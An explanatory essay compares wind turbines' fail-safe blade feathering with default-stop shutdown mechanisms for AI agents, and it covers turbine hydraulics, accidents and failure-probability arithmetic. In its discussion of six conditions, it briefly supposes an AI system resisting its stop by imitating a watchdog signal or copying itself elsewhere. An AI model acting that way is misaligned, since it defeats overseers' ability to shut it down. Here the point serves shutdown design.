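# Stopping AI systems by default when control is lost: what the fail-safe blades of wind turbines can and cannot teach

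## The comparison and the conditions it depends on

When a large wind turbine loses its connection to the electricity grid in a strong wind, its blades turn until they stand roughly edge-on to the wind, and within seconds the rotor slows to a stop or a crawl. The blades move without an order, because the signal that held them in their working position has disappeared. Engineers call this design fail-safe. It suggests building AI systems that would stop whenever they lost contact with the people in charge of them, even if nobody noticed the trouble and sent an order. Whether this would work for AI depends on several conditions that are easy to overlook because turbines meet them so naturally.

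Grid loss is dangerous because the generator also acts as a brake. It resists the rotor as it converts the rotor's motion into electricity, and in steady running that resistance balances the push of the wind. When the grid has no voltage, the generator cannot deliver power to it, and in the simulations in *Model Reference Control for Wind Turbine Systems in Full Load Region* (2024) the generator's torque then has to fall to zero. The wind keeps pushing, so the rotor speeds up. Loss of the electrical network during power production is one of the standard load cases in the turbine design rules of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

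*Description and Analysis of the Hardware Safety Systems* (LeBlanc and Paquette, 2016) documents the stopping equipment on a group of research turbines of about 200 kilowatts each at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Each turbine has a 24-volt circuit that must stay closed for the machine to run. Two relays measure the voltage and frequency of the grid, and if either goes outside set limits, the relays open and break the circuit. The valves that let the controller steer the blades then lose power, which makes them route hydraulic fluid past the controller and push the blades all the way round. The software gets a notification but plays no part in the stop.

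LeBlanc and Paquette also simulated a worse case, in which a fault both disables the controller and disconnects the generator. The rotor ran free until it reached 52.7 revolutions per minute, 20% above its normal speed, and tripped the overspeed protection. The blades and brake together then stopped it in about 5 to 8.5 seconds. With the blades stuck and only the brake working, the stop took 12 to 17 seconds in winds near the turbine's rated speed. In winds of 20 meters per second, the brake could not stop the rotor, because a rotor with unturned blades catches the wind more efficiently as it slows, and its torque grew until it exceeded what the brake could hold.

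### Why a turbine has to stop by default

DNV/Risø's *Guidelines for Design of Wind Turbines*, a handbook from a Norwegian certification company and a Danish national laboratory, gives the power of a turbine as

P = ½ · ρ · V³ · A · C_P

where ρ is the density of the air, V the wind speed, A the area that the rotor sweeps, and C_P an efficiency factor that does not normally exceed one half. Because the wind speed enters as a cube, twice the wind carries eight times the power. One of the gusts that LeBlanc and Paquette simulated, from 12 to 18 meters per second in three seconds, more than triples it.

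Once the turbine is standing, the efficiency factor is the only quantity in the formula that anyone can change much, and turning the blades out of the wind drives it toward zero. Most machines stop when their source of power is cut off, but nobody can cut off the wind, so a turbine that has lost both its grid and its controller keeps gaining energy until the blades turn out of the wind or something breaks. According to the DNV/Risø handbook, a runaway rotor can throw parts a kilometer or more. If stopping the turbine required a command, an operator would have to see an alarm, make a decision and send the command, possibly over the same line that had just failed.

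### Feathering, safe states and two kinds of stop

A blade's pitch is its angle about its own long axis. Large turbines feather their blades, which means turning them to a pitch of about 90 degrees, where the wind no longer drives the rotor. People who use the turbine as a comparison often call this furling. On small turbines, furling is a different maneuver, in which the whole rotor yaws or tilts out of the wind (*Development and Validation of an Aeroelastic Model* uses the word in this sense). Furling captures energy poorly in high winds, according to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Soft-Stall Control versus Furling Control for Small Wind Turbine Power Regulation*.

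A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a system unattended without its causing the harm they want to prevent. For a turbine in a storm, that harm is overspeed, and a feathered rotor is safe from it even if it still turns slightly. The IEC's *Wind turbines* (2005) defines a parked turbine as either at a standstill or idling, which means turning slowly without producing electricity. Somebody may mind the lost electricity, so it always makes sense to ask which harm a safe state prevents.

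The control channel is the hydraulic line, wire or network connection that carries operators' instructions to a system. A commanded stop happens only if somebody sends a stop order, the order arrives and the system obeys it, whereas a default stop happens whenever permission to run no longer arrives.

The physical difference between the two can be small. On the Sandia turbines, optical fiber connects emergency buttons in the control building to each machine. According to LeBlanc and Paquette, the building transmits a continuous signal, and a receiver in the turbine holds the safety circuit closed for as long as the signal arrives. Pressing a button stops the turbine, and so does a cut cable, a frozen signal or a power failure at either end. If pressing the button instead sent a stop order over the same fiber, a cut cable would disable the button.

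### What there is to stop in an AI deployment

A trained AI model is physically a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which encode whatever the model can do, but the file does nothing by itself. To run the model, an inference server (a computer and its software) loads the weights, takes in text and returns text. The server also keeps some working memory for each job, chiefly what *AgenTEE* (2026) calls the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results to speed up each further step. Switching off the server ends the output and clears that memory, but the weights stay on disk.

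A simple chatbot is not much more than this. An agent adds a program around the model that can act on the model's output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, calls this program the harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) works through the example of a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness collects what the job needs, such as the user's location and descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, and sends it to the model with the request. The model returns a structured reply that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model.

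This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model returns an ordinary message to the user. By then the agent may have made many changes. OpenAI points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine, which the final message only reports.

Agents that run other people's systems can affect more. The one in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) manages a cluster of servers. It takes tasks from people and automated alerts, reads logs, sends requests to the cloud provider, runs scripts it has generated, and may hand parts of the job to other agents. Much of this requires credentials, which are keys or tokens that other systems accept as proof of authority. Withdrawing them is therefore a way to stop an agent's actions without changing the model. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), this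 is harder than removing a departing employee's access, and many events should trigger it, such as a finished task, a changed prompt, a leaked key, or a corrupted memory.

Operators' instructions reach all of this over a network, and the model's host, the company that runs the harness and the owner of the systems that the tools touch may be three different organizations. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026), therefore sorts possible shutdowns by level and by who has technical control at each level, which need not be the developer. A shutdown might block a single network address, disconnect a single chip or take a whole data center offline. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, who contrasts this with a factory and its "one big switch". Michael Vermeer of the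 RAND Corporation sees less difficulty in the local case, where a company controls the servers and stopping the system can mean unplugging a cable, but considers a worldwide shutdown close to impossible.

People can often cut an AI system's power supply, whereas they cannot stop the wind that drives a turbine. The two are alike in that losing the operators' connection takes away nothing they need to keep running. In an AI agent's loop, the inference server still responds, the credentials still work, and each tool result leads to the next step. Unless somebody has built in an interruption, the loop continues until the task ends or something else fails.

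### The argument as six conditions

No published work seems to set out the comparison in full, though parts of it are in print. Ji and colleagues liken AI kill switches to the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants. Hall reports a suggestion of Nitzberg's for chips that operate only while a message keeps arriving, which would be a default stop; the kill switch bills in Congress are mostly about stopping on command. Reconstructed from such parts, the argument is that a default stop will protect people when they lose control of a system, provided that six things are true:

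1. The stop can be tested.
2. There is a safe state.
3. Silence on the control channel triggers the stop.
4. Needless stops are affordable.
5. The stop does not depend on whatever failed.
6. The thing being stopped does not act against the stop.

All six conditions approximately hold for a well-maintained turbine. For an AI deployment, someone has to show separately that each one holds, and the consequences depend on which one fails.

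Testing matters because safety equipment spends most of its life idle. The IEC standard uses the term "dormant failure" for a fault that stays undetected during normal operation. A stuck valve in a stopping mechanism is one example, since the turbine runs normally until it needs an emergency stop. Operators can stop a turbine on purpose and time it. High winds also provide some testing, because turbines shut down automatically when the wind passes about 55 miles per hour, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How Do Wind Turbines Survive Severe Weather and Storms?* (2024). A storm stop directed by the controller exercises the blades but doesn't test the circuit that has to work when the controller has failed. An AI system's stop might work even if nobody could test it, but its owners would be trusting the design alone, with no failure rate to weigh against the risk.

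The Department of Energy's account also gives a good example of a safe state. In March 2017, a winter storm brought winds of more than 70 miles per hour to the Block Island wind farm off Rhode Island. All five turbines shut down for several hours, then started up again, and only the output from those hours was lost. An airliner in flight has no comparable state, and stopping its engines would make it less safe. If other work depends on an AI system from minute to minute, the system is like the airliner, and stopping it by default exchanges one harm for another. Its designers would need a different default, perhaps a reduced mode or a handover to people, and the feathered blade offers little guidance on how to build one.

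A fail-safe stop must trigger when the control signal freezes as well as when it disappears. A watchdog relay on the Sandia turbines monitors a signal that the controller must keep changing. If the software freezes, the signal sticks at a constant value, and the relay opens the emergency circuit as it would for a lost signal. A relay that checked only for voltage on the wire would let a frozen controller run the turbine indefinitely. A system that does not stop automatically in these cases depends on operators sending a stop command, which works only while the communication channel does.

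The drawback of stopping whenever a signal is lost is that a fault in the signal or the safety equipment, such as a loose connector, can halt a system that was in no danger. These needless stops do little harm to a turbine, but they do some. Emergency stops and grid losses reverse the torque in the drivetrain, and *Fleetwide data-enabled reliability improvement of wind turbines* (2019) presents evidence that grid losses make gearbox bearings slip. Sandia's engineers put a battery backup on the 24-volt supply partly so that a failed power supply would not immediately trigger an emergency stop. This sensible concession shows how needless stops create pressure to weaken the default. If they cause too much damage or disruption, people lengthen the time limits, add exceptions or bypass the circuit until the system no longer stops by default, even though its documentation says it does.

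At an expert meeting of IEA Wind (1988), an international research program, most parties already agreed that a turbine needs at least two safety systems that are independent of each other and of different types. Independence from the grid matters as much. *Wind turbine blades that change pitch boost wind power efficiency* (Repas, 2011) explains that turbines with electric pitch motors have their backup batteries in the rotating hub, so that power remains available if the grid or the sliding contacts between hub and housing fail. Without such independence, a single event can disable both control and the means of stopping, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

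The last condition concerns how the thing being stopped behaves. A rotor does resist braking, as the brake-only simulation at 20 meters per second showed. But that resistance follows from the shape of the blades and the speed of the wind, so engineers can calculate it beforehand, and it is the same whether or not anyone is running a test. If an AI system acted against its own stop, for example by imitating the watchdog signal or keeping a copy of itself elsewhere, the other conditions would be weakened too. A successful test would show only how the system behaves during tests, and losing the signal would not trigger a stop if the system could supply the signal itself. Failure rates that assume chance faults would mean little. The designer's problem would be closer to computer security, which requires anticipating what an opponent will try next.

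## How turbine blades feather without outside power

Sandia's three research turbines are Vestas V27s, a small and fairly old design with hydraulics simple enough to follow valve by valve. After one collapsed in 2014, Sandia wanted to know whether a single fault could disable both the blades and the brake. To find out, Stirrup, Chamberlin and Curran (2015) examined the hydraulic system component by component in *Scaled Wind Farm Technology Hydraulic System Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*.

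### From lost current to a standing rotor

While a V27 runs, a pump keeps its oil at 75 to 90 bar, about 75 to 90 times atmospheric pressure. The oil pushes on a piston called the pitch ram, which rotates the blades through a linkage. Pressure on one side of the piston turns the blades toward their working position at 0 degrees, and pressure on the other turns them toward feather. The controller makes small corrections through a proportional valve, which can send oil to either side.

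A pair of solenoid valves can override those corrections. Current through a solenoid valve's coil holds the valve in one position, and the valve returns to a resting position when the current stops. When the safety circuit opens, both valves return to their resting positions and connect the stored pressure directly to the feather side of the ram. The proportional valve closes at the same moment, so a faulty controller cannot push the blades back. Another valve on the feather line lets oil in but not out, which keeps the blades feathered even if the pressure behind them leaks away.

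The brake needs current to stay off. It has its own store of oil at about 19 bar, which a solenoid valve keeps from reaching the brake calipers while the valve's coil has power. In an emergency stop, the calipers close while the blades are still turning toward feather, and they keep holding the rotor after it stops.

When current returns to a V27's circuit, the turbine stays in its emergency stop until an operator commands it out of that state. After an unplanned stop, Sandia's procedures require an incident report and an inspection before the operator does so. *Method and system for wind turbine blade movement* (Teichmann, 2008), a General Electric patent, describes a different design, in which the control unit resets the turbine when power returns and the turbine begins generating again.

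The V27 has one more fallback if the stored pressure is missing too. Air flowing over the moving blades tends to twist them toward feather, and only oil pressure holds them at their working pitch. Without that pressure, they turn to feather by themselves, even in high winds. Stirrup and colleagues call this passive pitch and note that it works only if oil can leave one side of the ram and enter the other. A blocked line would lock the blades where they were.

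### Where the energy comes from

A power failure also stops the pump, so the oil that drives the ram has to come from storage. An accumulator is a pressure vessel that holds oil on one side and compressed gas on the other. Windpower Engineering, a trade magazine, calls it "a sort of hydraulic battery". While the turbine runs normally, the pump forces oil in and squeezes the gas. When a valve opens, the gas expands and pushes the oil out toward the ram. The pressure falls as the gas expands, so designers have to make the accumulator large enough to finish the stroke. An accumulator is useless if its gas has leaked out, so Bhola, Wrat and colleagues (2025), in *Review of Fault Detection and Diagnosis Methods*, recommend monitoring the gas charge.

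Popular explanations often mention a spring instead. Repas describes a hydraulic actuator that works against a spring, and the spring takes over when the oil pressure is lost. Some designs do contain a spring, such as the one in Teichmann's patent, where a mechanism keeps a torsion spring wound during normal operation and releases it when the electricity fails. Gears between the spring and the blade limit the force. The idea is much older than electricity generation. According to Anderson's textbook *Wind Turbines*, Herne Mill in Kent, which dates from 1789, had spring-loaded slats that varied the load of the wind on its sails.

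In many large turbines, a hydraulic accumulator turns the blade, rather than a metal spring. In Steffensen's (2010) patent application, *System For Rotating A Wind Turbine Blade*, the emergency accumulator contains a "resilient member", which may be a spring or a pressurized gas such as air. A separate, small spring sits in the valve that releases the oil. During normal running, hydraulic pressure holds the valve shut against this spring. When that pressure is lost, the spring opens the valve and the accumulator turns the blade.

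Electric pitch systems use a motor and gears to turn the blade, and they draw on batteries or ultracapacitors when the supply fails. An ultracapacitor stores charge directly instead of through a chemical reaction. It needs maintenance less often than a battery, an advantage in a rotating hub high above the ground, where Repas gives batteries a life of only two to three years. Wind Systems' *Advanced Blade Pitch Systems*, an industry article, expects ultracapacitors to replace batteries almost entirely. (In a data center, backup batteries do the opposite job and keep the machines running.)

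An electric drive depends on more working parts than a released accumulator. The battery must hold its charge, and the motor, its electronics and the wiring between them must all work just after something else in the turbine has failed. Teichmann proposes two backups. A capacitor or battery drives the pitch motors first, and if lightning or a surge from the grid has damaged the electrical system, the spring or a pressurized fluid takes over.

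The spinning rotor stores a large amount of energy. Teichmann proposes using it by running the main generator as a brake and feeding its output to the pitch motors, which need only a small fraction of what the generator can supply. This would also slow the rotor. But it needs a working controller to disconnect the turbine from the grid and reroute the current, and a capacitor to supply power during the changeover, so it could not replace the mechanical backup.

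Older machines took energy from the rotor in a simpler way. Many had blades at a fixed pitch and relied on stall, the loss of lift when air meets a blade at too steep an angle, to limit their power in strong winds. The 1956 Gedser turbine in Denmark, which Anderson considers arguably the first modern horizontal-axis turbine, combined such a rotor with air brakes. *Modeling and control of modern wind turbine systems* (2017) still lists brakes on the blade tips as an alternative to turning the whole blade. In the centrifugal version, the outermost piece of each blade can slide and twist on a shaft, and a cable, spring or hydraulic cylinder holds it in line. When the restraint releases or the rotor spins fast enough to overcome it, the tip moves outward along a spiral guide and turns broadside to its path. The centrifugal force that moves the tip grows with the square of the rotor's speed, so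 at 20% overspeed it is 44% stronger than normal. But fixed-pitch rotors did not scale well to megawatt size, according to Anderson, and variable pitch gave designers more energy from a lighter rotor.

The trade press disagrees about whether hydraulic or electric systems now dominate. Windpower Engineering reports that hydraulic systems are more common on turbines above 3 megawatts, while Wind Systems reports that the vast majority of newer designs are electric, largely because hydraulic systems leak oil. The backup energy usually comes from a pressurized accumulator, a battery or an ultracapacitor.

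### Why each blade has its own drive

A single ram moves all the blades of a V27, so one jammed linkage could leave every blade at its working pitch. Larger turbines avoid this. *Reliability of electrical and hydraulic pitch systems in wind turbines* (Walgern, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) reports that safety requirements call for each blade to have its own, entirely independent pitch system. Independent drives also help in normal operation, because the wind at the top of the rotor's circle may differ a good deal from the wind at the bottom, and the controller can adjust each blade separately during every turn.

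North American Clean Energy's *Moog Earns TÜV Rheinland Certification for Safety on Wind Turbines*, which covers one manufacturer's electric pitch drive, explains that designers size three-bladed turbines so that feathering two blades is enough to slow the rotor. The third blade may still catch the wind, but the other two no longer help turn the rotor, and they create drag because they move broadside through the air as it turns.

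The gain from this arrangement is easy to estimate. If each drive fails independently with probability p when needed, the stop as a whole fails only when at least two drives fail, which has the probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For small p this is close to 3p². If each drive failed once in 100 demands, the rotor would fail to stop about three times in 10,000, whereas a single shared drive of the same quality would fail 100 times in 10,000. The calculation assumes that the drives fail independently. Three batteries of the same age in the same cold hub can all be flat on the same night, and then the second and third drives add almost no protection.

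A rotor with one blade stuck is also unevenly loaded, even if it is slowing down. Kammer and Braicks describe a system for this case in a patent document. If the generator's resistance has disappeared and a blade has failed to pitch, a processor lowers the speed at which the mechanical brake comes on. The brake then slows the rotor until its speed falls below a second, lower threshold. The system can also change how fast a blade moves toward feather once it has detected the failure. Unlike the basic stop, these refinements need working sensors and a working processor.

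Wind Systems expects some offshore turbines to use several smaller motors on each blade, so that one failed motor does not disable the blade. The article's main reason is commercial. Bad weather can delay repairs offshore, and the remaining motors can keep the turbine producing power, at reduced load, until a crew reaches it.

### How long the blades have

The time available for all this is short, and we can estimate it from a standard design. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) designed a 5-megawatt turbine on paper so that researchers could test their ideas on the same machine. *Definition of a 5-MW Reference Wind Turbine for Offshore System Development* (Jason Jonkman and colleagues, 2009) specifies a rotor 126 meters across that turns at 12.1 revolutions per minute (1.267 radians per second) at rated power.

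At that speed the wind delivers about 5.3 megawatts of mechanical power to the shaft. Dividing power by rotational speed gives a torque of 4.18 million newton meters. Once the generator stops resisting, all of this torque accelerates the rotor at a rate of

α = T / I

where T is the torque and I the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change the speed of everything that spins.

The value of I has caused some confusion. In *A Query Regarding the Calculation of Rotor Inertia*, a thread on a forum for users of NREL's simulation software, one researcher had arrived at about 5 million kilogram square meters, which is the contribution of the generator alone. The generator is small, but it spins 97 times as fast as the rotor, so its inertia is multiplied by 97² when referred to the slow shaft. Jonkman replied that the rotor adds 38.7 million, for a total of 43.8 million.

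With these values the rotor accelerates at 0.095 radians per second squared, gaining about 7.5% of its rated speed each second. It gains 10% in 1.3 seconds and 20% in 2.7 seconds. These figures assume constant torque. In a steady wind the torque would fall slightly as the rotor sped up, which would allow a little more time, but a rising gust would allow less.

At 8 degrees per second, the reference turbine's limit, the blades take just over 11 seconds to turn the full 90 degrees to feather. The design works because the wind's torque disappears long before then. If full torque lasted the whole 11 seconds, the rotor would reach 22 revolutions per minute, 85% above its rated speed.

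Blade tips move much faster than the wind, so they meet the air almost head-on. At rated power, they move at 80 meters per second through a wind of 11.4 meters per second, and the air reaches them at an angle of about 8 degrees to the plane in which the rotor turns. The angle is even smaller when the calculation includes how much the rotor slows the wind in front of it. Lift depends on the few degrees between this airflow and the blade. Turning the blade by those few degrees removes most of the lift, and turning it further makes the lift act backward and slow the rotor. Steffensen's emergency system therefore turns the blade quickly through the first 6 to 8 degrees before it does anything else.

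A rough model shows how much this helps. Suppose that the torque falls in a straight line and reaches zero after θ degrees of pitch, that the blades turn at r degrees per second, and that t seconds pass before they begin to move. The rotor's peak speed then exceeds its rated speed by a fraction of about

(T / IΩ) · (t + θ / 2r)

where Ω is the rated speed. With θ at 10 degrees, r at 8 degrees per second and no delay, the result is just under 5%. Each second of delay adds another 7.5%.

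The usual speed limits leave little room for delay. In *Constrained Power Reference Control for Wind Turbines* (2021), a turbine's supervisory controller begins a shutdown when the generator reaches 120% of its rated speed. In the simple model, blades that started to move within about two seconds of losing the grid would keep the rotor below that limit. If they didn't move until the overspeed sensor tripped, they would start 2.7 seconds late and the rotor would peak near 125%. The loss of supply is therefore a better trigger than the overspeed it causes, and turbines keep the speed sensor as a backup.

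The mechanical brake on this machine cannot make up for stuck blades. NREL's specification gives it a torque of about 28,000 newton meters on the fast shaft. Through the gearbox, that becomes 2.7 million newton meters on the rotor, about 65% of the torque the wind supplies at rated power. The brake also takes 0.6 seconds to engage fully. With the blades stuck and the brake on, the rotor's speed would still rise 10% in a little over three seconds. In Sandia's simulations, the brake on the much smaller V27 stopped the rotor by itself near rated wind speed, so the outcome depends on how large a brake the designers choose. On multimegawatt turbines, they generally rely on the blades to slow the rotor and use the brake to finish the stop and hold the rotor in place.

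### What a sudden stop does to the turbine

Feathering the blades as fast as the actuators allow can strain the turbine. The lift that drives the rotor also produces thrust, which pushes the rotor downwind and bends the tower slightly backward. Rapid feathering removes this thrust within a second or two, and the tower swings forward. If the blades keep feathering quickly while the rotor is still spinning fast, the thrust reverses and pulls the top of the turbine into the wind. Steffensen warns of extreme loads on both the blades and the tower when this happens.

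Turning the blades too slowly is also harmful because it lets the rotor overspeed, which can damage components. Aerodynamic loads also grow roughly with the square of the rotor's speed. For a long time, designers compromised on about 10 degrees per second, using a flow valve in the hydraulic line to control the rate. Steffensen criticizes these valves as inexact because the real rate might be 11 degrees per second, enough to increase the loads considerably, and it changes with the oil's temperature.

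A better approach is to start fast and finish slowly. An earlier method that Steffensen reviews reduced the pitch rate from 10 to 5 degrees per second during the stop, but it relied on the turbine's control system, which may be the part that has failed. Steffensen gets a similar effect with hydraulics. As the piston moves, it pushes oil out of its far side into a small vessel that offers little resistance. When that vessel is full, the remaining oil has to flow through a narrow passage into a second one, and the blade slows down. The size of the first vessel sets the angle at which this happens. Nothing has to measure the blade's position or compute a speed. The patent application doesn't show that the design works well in service, but it does show that a stop can be designed to slow partway through without depending on a computer.

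Manufacturers of electric systems use software to match the blades' response to the fault. KEBA's *More functional safety through intelligent software*, which describes the company's own product, says the systems on the market react to every fault as if it were the worst case. A failed temperature sensor then strains the blades and tower as much as a grid collapse in a strong wind. KEBA's drive can store up to four speed profiles, and the turbine's controller selects one to suit the fault. The gentler profiles are useful for minor faults, but a crashed controller cannot select a profile, so one of the stored profiles must be safe for the drive to use without instructions.

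The V27 makes a cruder distinction with its operating states. In Pause, the turbine disconnects its generator and slows the rotor under control to avoid the high loads of faster stops. Stop turns the blades straight to feather but leaves the brake off. Emergency Stop feathers the blades and applies the brake, and the turbine uses it only for conditions such as overspeed, an overheated brake disk or a power failure. Excessive shaking triggers only a Stop, because sudden braking could make the problem worse. A loss of power leads directly to an Emergency Stop, even on a calm day, because the valves respond the same way to dangerous and harmless power failures.

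A turbine can avoid some harsh stops if it gets a warning. *Fleetwide data-enabled reliability improvement of wind turbines* proposes that the first rows of a wind farm to meet a storm should alert the rows behind them. Each of those rows would then keep producing power for a calculated time and shut down gently before the storm arrived, sparing its gearboxes an emergency stop. The emergency mechanism would act less often, but turbines would still need it because a grid failure gives no such warning.

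Feathering alone may not protect a rotor. KEBA reports that on turbines of about 4 to 5 megawatts and above, certain winds can make a feathered blade oscillate, and the oscillation can spread to the other blades. By then the controller has gone into sleep mode and no longer monitors them. KEBA's remedy is to move one blade slightly out of the feathered position before the system shuts down, so that the turbine can stand unattended without fatigue from the oscillation.

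## How turbine stops fail, and what testing achieves

A dormant failure can develop gradually. An accumulator, for instance, can lose much of its gas while the turbine runs normally, because the pump keeps up the oil pressure. Once the pump stops, the volume of oil that the gas can push out, at a constant temperature, is

ΔV = k · (1/p₂ − 1/p₁)

where p₁ is the pressure at the start, p₂ the lowest pressure that can still turn the blade, and k a constant proportional to the amount of gas. An accumulator that has lost half its gas therefore delivers half the oil, and the blade may stop partway to feather. (Gas that expands quickly also cools, which reduces the volume further but leaves the proportion the same.)

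The gas can leak into the air or past the piston's seals into the oil, and oil can leak past the seals into the gas. According to Bhola and colleagues, turbine designers prefer pistons to flexible bladders partly because bladders have failed catastrophically, whereas a piston accumulator fails gradually. Gradual failure is an advantage only if someone measures the gas while it is happening.

Measuring an accumulator's gas charge automatically is difficult. One detector that Bhola and colleagues review uses small variations in oil pressure to detect leaks, but it needs an accumulator that is constantly filling and emptying, so it cannot monitor one that stands idle until an emergency. Another method could distinguish four gas charges between 90 and 115 bar when the hydraulic system repeated a fixed work cycle. Under random cycles, which are typical of pitch systems, its best version was right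 only 66% of the time.

Battery aging is similarly hard to notice. An old battery stores less charge and has a higher internal resistance, but its voltage can look normal while almost no current flows. When a pitch motor draws a heavy current, the voltage drops by the current times the resistance, possibly to less than the motor needs. Detecting this beforehand requires testing the battery under a realistic load.

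Bhola and colleagues drew fault trees for the pump, relief valve, accumulator, oil and hoses to trace such faults to their causes. A fault tree starts from a failure and branches downward into the things that could produce it. In these trees, any single cause on a branch is enough to produce the failure, and the same few causes recur, mainly contaminated oil and poor maintenance. Dirt can wear out a pump's seals and also make a relief valve stick, so one bad batch of oil threatens several parts at once. The trees help an inspector decide where to look, but they contain no probabilities, so they cannot show how often a stop will fail.

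Field data show that pitch parts break often, but not how often they fail in an emergency. *Feasibility Study of a Simulation Driven Approach for Estimating Reliability* (Liniger, Soltani and colleagues, 2018) cites surveys from 2010 and 2015 that found the pitch system to be the least reliable part of a turbine, responsible for over 20% of total downtime. But downtime mostly measures detected faults. A turbine with a flat emergency battery and no alarm keeps producing electricity and adds nothing to the downtime figures until it needs the battery.

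Calculating failure rates from the design does not work well either. Liniger and colleagues applied failure formulas from a handbook to a simulated hydraulic pitch system. With the oil at 50 degrees Celsius, the predicted failure rates were at least ten times the field rates for every group of components except hoses. Part of the gap may exist because the simulated turbine was larger than those in the field data, but a tenfold error is too large for a safety estimate.

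### When people disable the stop

On March 6, 2009, contractors at the Noble Altona wind farm in northern New York were changing the settings on a bank of relays when they accidentally cut the power. The farm's 65 turbines were supposed to go into a safe mode whenever they lost power, and most of those on the affected circuit did, but Turbines 42 and 59 did not. According to the New York Public Service Commission's *Order to Show Cause* (2010), Turbine 42 reached about three times its design speed, its blades apparently hit the tower, and the tower collapsed. Turbine 59 also spun out of control and damaged a blade before workers restored the power and put it into safe mode.

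The state's investigators found jumper wires in both turbines. A jumper wire joins two points of a circuit directly, so it can keep current flowing even when a contact opens to stop it. These wires prevented the turbines from moving to safe mode. Somebody had installed them after the final acceptance tests, so those tests could not have detected them.

In response, the New York Public Service Commission planned a permit condition requiring future wind farms to demonstrate, before they began operating, that their turbines shut down safely on loss of power. This improves on relying on design drawings, but it cannot catch a wire added a year later. The commission also planned to require maintenance that followed the manufacturer's recommendations. It later closed the Altona case after independent reviews of the company's records, procedures and site conditions, according to North American Windpower's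 *N.Y. PSC Closes Investigation Into Noble Turbine Failure*.

An accident at Havøygavlen in Arctic Norway was harder to excuse because the fault was known beforehand. A warning showed that the batteries for the pitch drives were too low, and an automatic lockout should have kept the turbine from starting. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that an engineer disabled the lockout in software to get the turbine running. The grid supply then failed in a wind of 15 meters per second. The rotor reached 44 revolutions per minute, against a normal limit of 19, and tore off along with the whole nacelle (the housing at the top of the tower).

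Within days, a Vestas test turbine in Denmark also sped up after a mistake in changes to its controller. Its main safety system failed too, but a secondary emergency system stopped the rotor. The tower stayed up, though all three blades were damaged.

People can also undo a successful stop. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, describes a turbine that shut itself down in a storm when its pitch control failed. The weather kept technicians from climbing the tower, so they diagnosed the fault remotely. One of them misread the data and moved the turbine into a position that let the rotor speed up. The overspeed protection activated, but worn brake blocks in the pitch system prevented it from stopping the rotor, and the tower snapped. Inspectors had visited every year but missed the wear because their checklist left out the linkage between the pitch motor and its brakes.

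Some parts break only when a stop uses them. In another ARIA case, an electronic fault triggered an automatic stop. The air brake at a blade's tip opened, the carbon pin holding it snapped, and the brake fell to the ground. A similar accident had happened at the same wind farm two years earlier.

### How often an idle stop fails

A proof test is a scheduled test meant to reveal hidden faults in equipment that normally stands idle. Its value depends on how often people do it. Suppose that a hidden fault appears at a constant rate λ, that a test every T hours finds every such fault, and that somebody repairs it immediately. A time t after the last test, the probability that the equipment is broken is about λt, as long as this is small. Averaged over the interval, that gives the average probability of failure on demand:

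PFD ≈ λT / 2

A fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the interval, which is where the 2 comes from.

If a stop develops one hidden fault per million hours and is tested once a year, it fails in about one in 230 emergencies. Monthly tests would reduce this to about one in 2,700. The fault rate is invented for illustration, but the yearly interval is realistic. Klima- og Energiministeriet (2008), Denmark's climate and energy ministry, told parliament that the energy company DONG serviced its roughly 350 onshore turbines twice a year but checked their safety functions only once a year.

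The assumption that a test finds every fault is the weakest part of the formula. If the yearly test misses one fault in ten, the missed faults accumulate for as long as the turbine stands. Over 20 years they add an average of 0.0088 to the risk, more than the faults the test does catch, and bring the total to about 0.013. A small gap in the checklist, like the brake linkage in France, nearly triples the risk. Testing the remaining parts more often does little to reduce this added risk.

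The formula also treats emergencies as unrelated to faults. But a storm can make a stop necessary and damage the equipment at the same time, so the true figure may be worse than the average.

### One fault in all three blades

Three separate pitch drives should improve these odds enormously. Suppose, generously, that feathering any one blade is enough to save the turbine. All three drives must then be broken at once, which at time t has a probability of (λt)³. Averaged over the year, that is

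(λT)³ / 4

or about 1.7 in 10 million with the same illustrative figures. (Simply cubing 0.0044 would give half as much. The three drives' faults accumulate over the same months, so they are most likely to coincide just before the yearly test.)

Now suppose that 5% of the hidden faults are common-cause failures that disable all three drives together. Engineers call this share β, and it adds

βλT / 2

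to the result. With β at 0.05, the stop fails about 2.2 times in 10,000, more than a thousand times as often as with fully independent drives. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared faults. A fourth identical drive would hardly change it.

The thousandfold increase assumes that one feathered blade is enough to stop the turbine. If the turbine needs two, as designers usually assume, independent faults alone give about 0.8 in 10,000, and shared faults raise the total to 2.9 in 10,000, a little under four times as much. In both cases shared faults contribute 2.2 in 10,000, which only more frequent tests or better separation can reduce.

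Spreading the tests out also helps. If technicians test one drive every four months instead of all three once a year, each drive still gets its yearly test, but a fault shared by all three stays hidden for two months on average instead of six. This works only if technicians who find a fault in one drive also check the other two.

A collapse in Wales shows how a shared fault can disable independent drives. In February 2022, a turbine at the Pant y Wal wind farm lost the power supply to its blades, ran too fast in a rising wind and fell. Nordex, the manufacturer, traced the cause to an uninterruptible power supply cabinet, safety equipment meant to keep power available when the main supply fails. According to Energy Voice's *Turbine collapse in Wales chalked up to overspeed*, the problem began in the cabinet for one blade and set off a chain of events that cut both main and backup power to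 all three. Without power, the blades stayed where they were and could not stop the turbine.

Neglect does not seem to explain this collapse. Nordex maintained the turbines under a 15-year contract and had a permanent team of seven technicians based there, according to a Welsh minister's written answer (Senedd, *WQ84566*, 2022). The Welsh Government (2022) understood it to be the first failure among 1,200 turbines of the model, which had run in the United Kingdom for over ten years. That is roughly one collapse in 12,000 turbine-years, but with only one event, the usual statistical limits allow a true rate more than five times higher or about 40 times lower.

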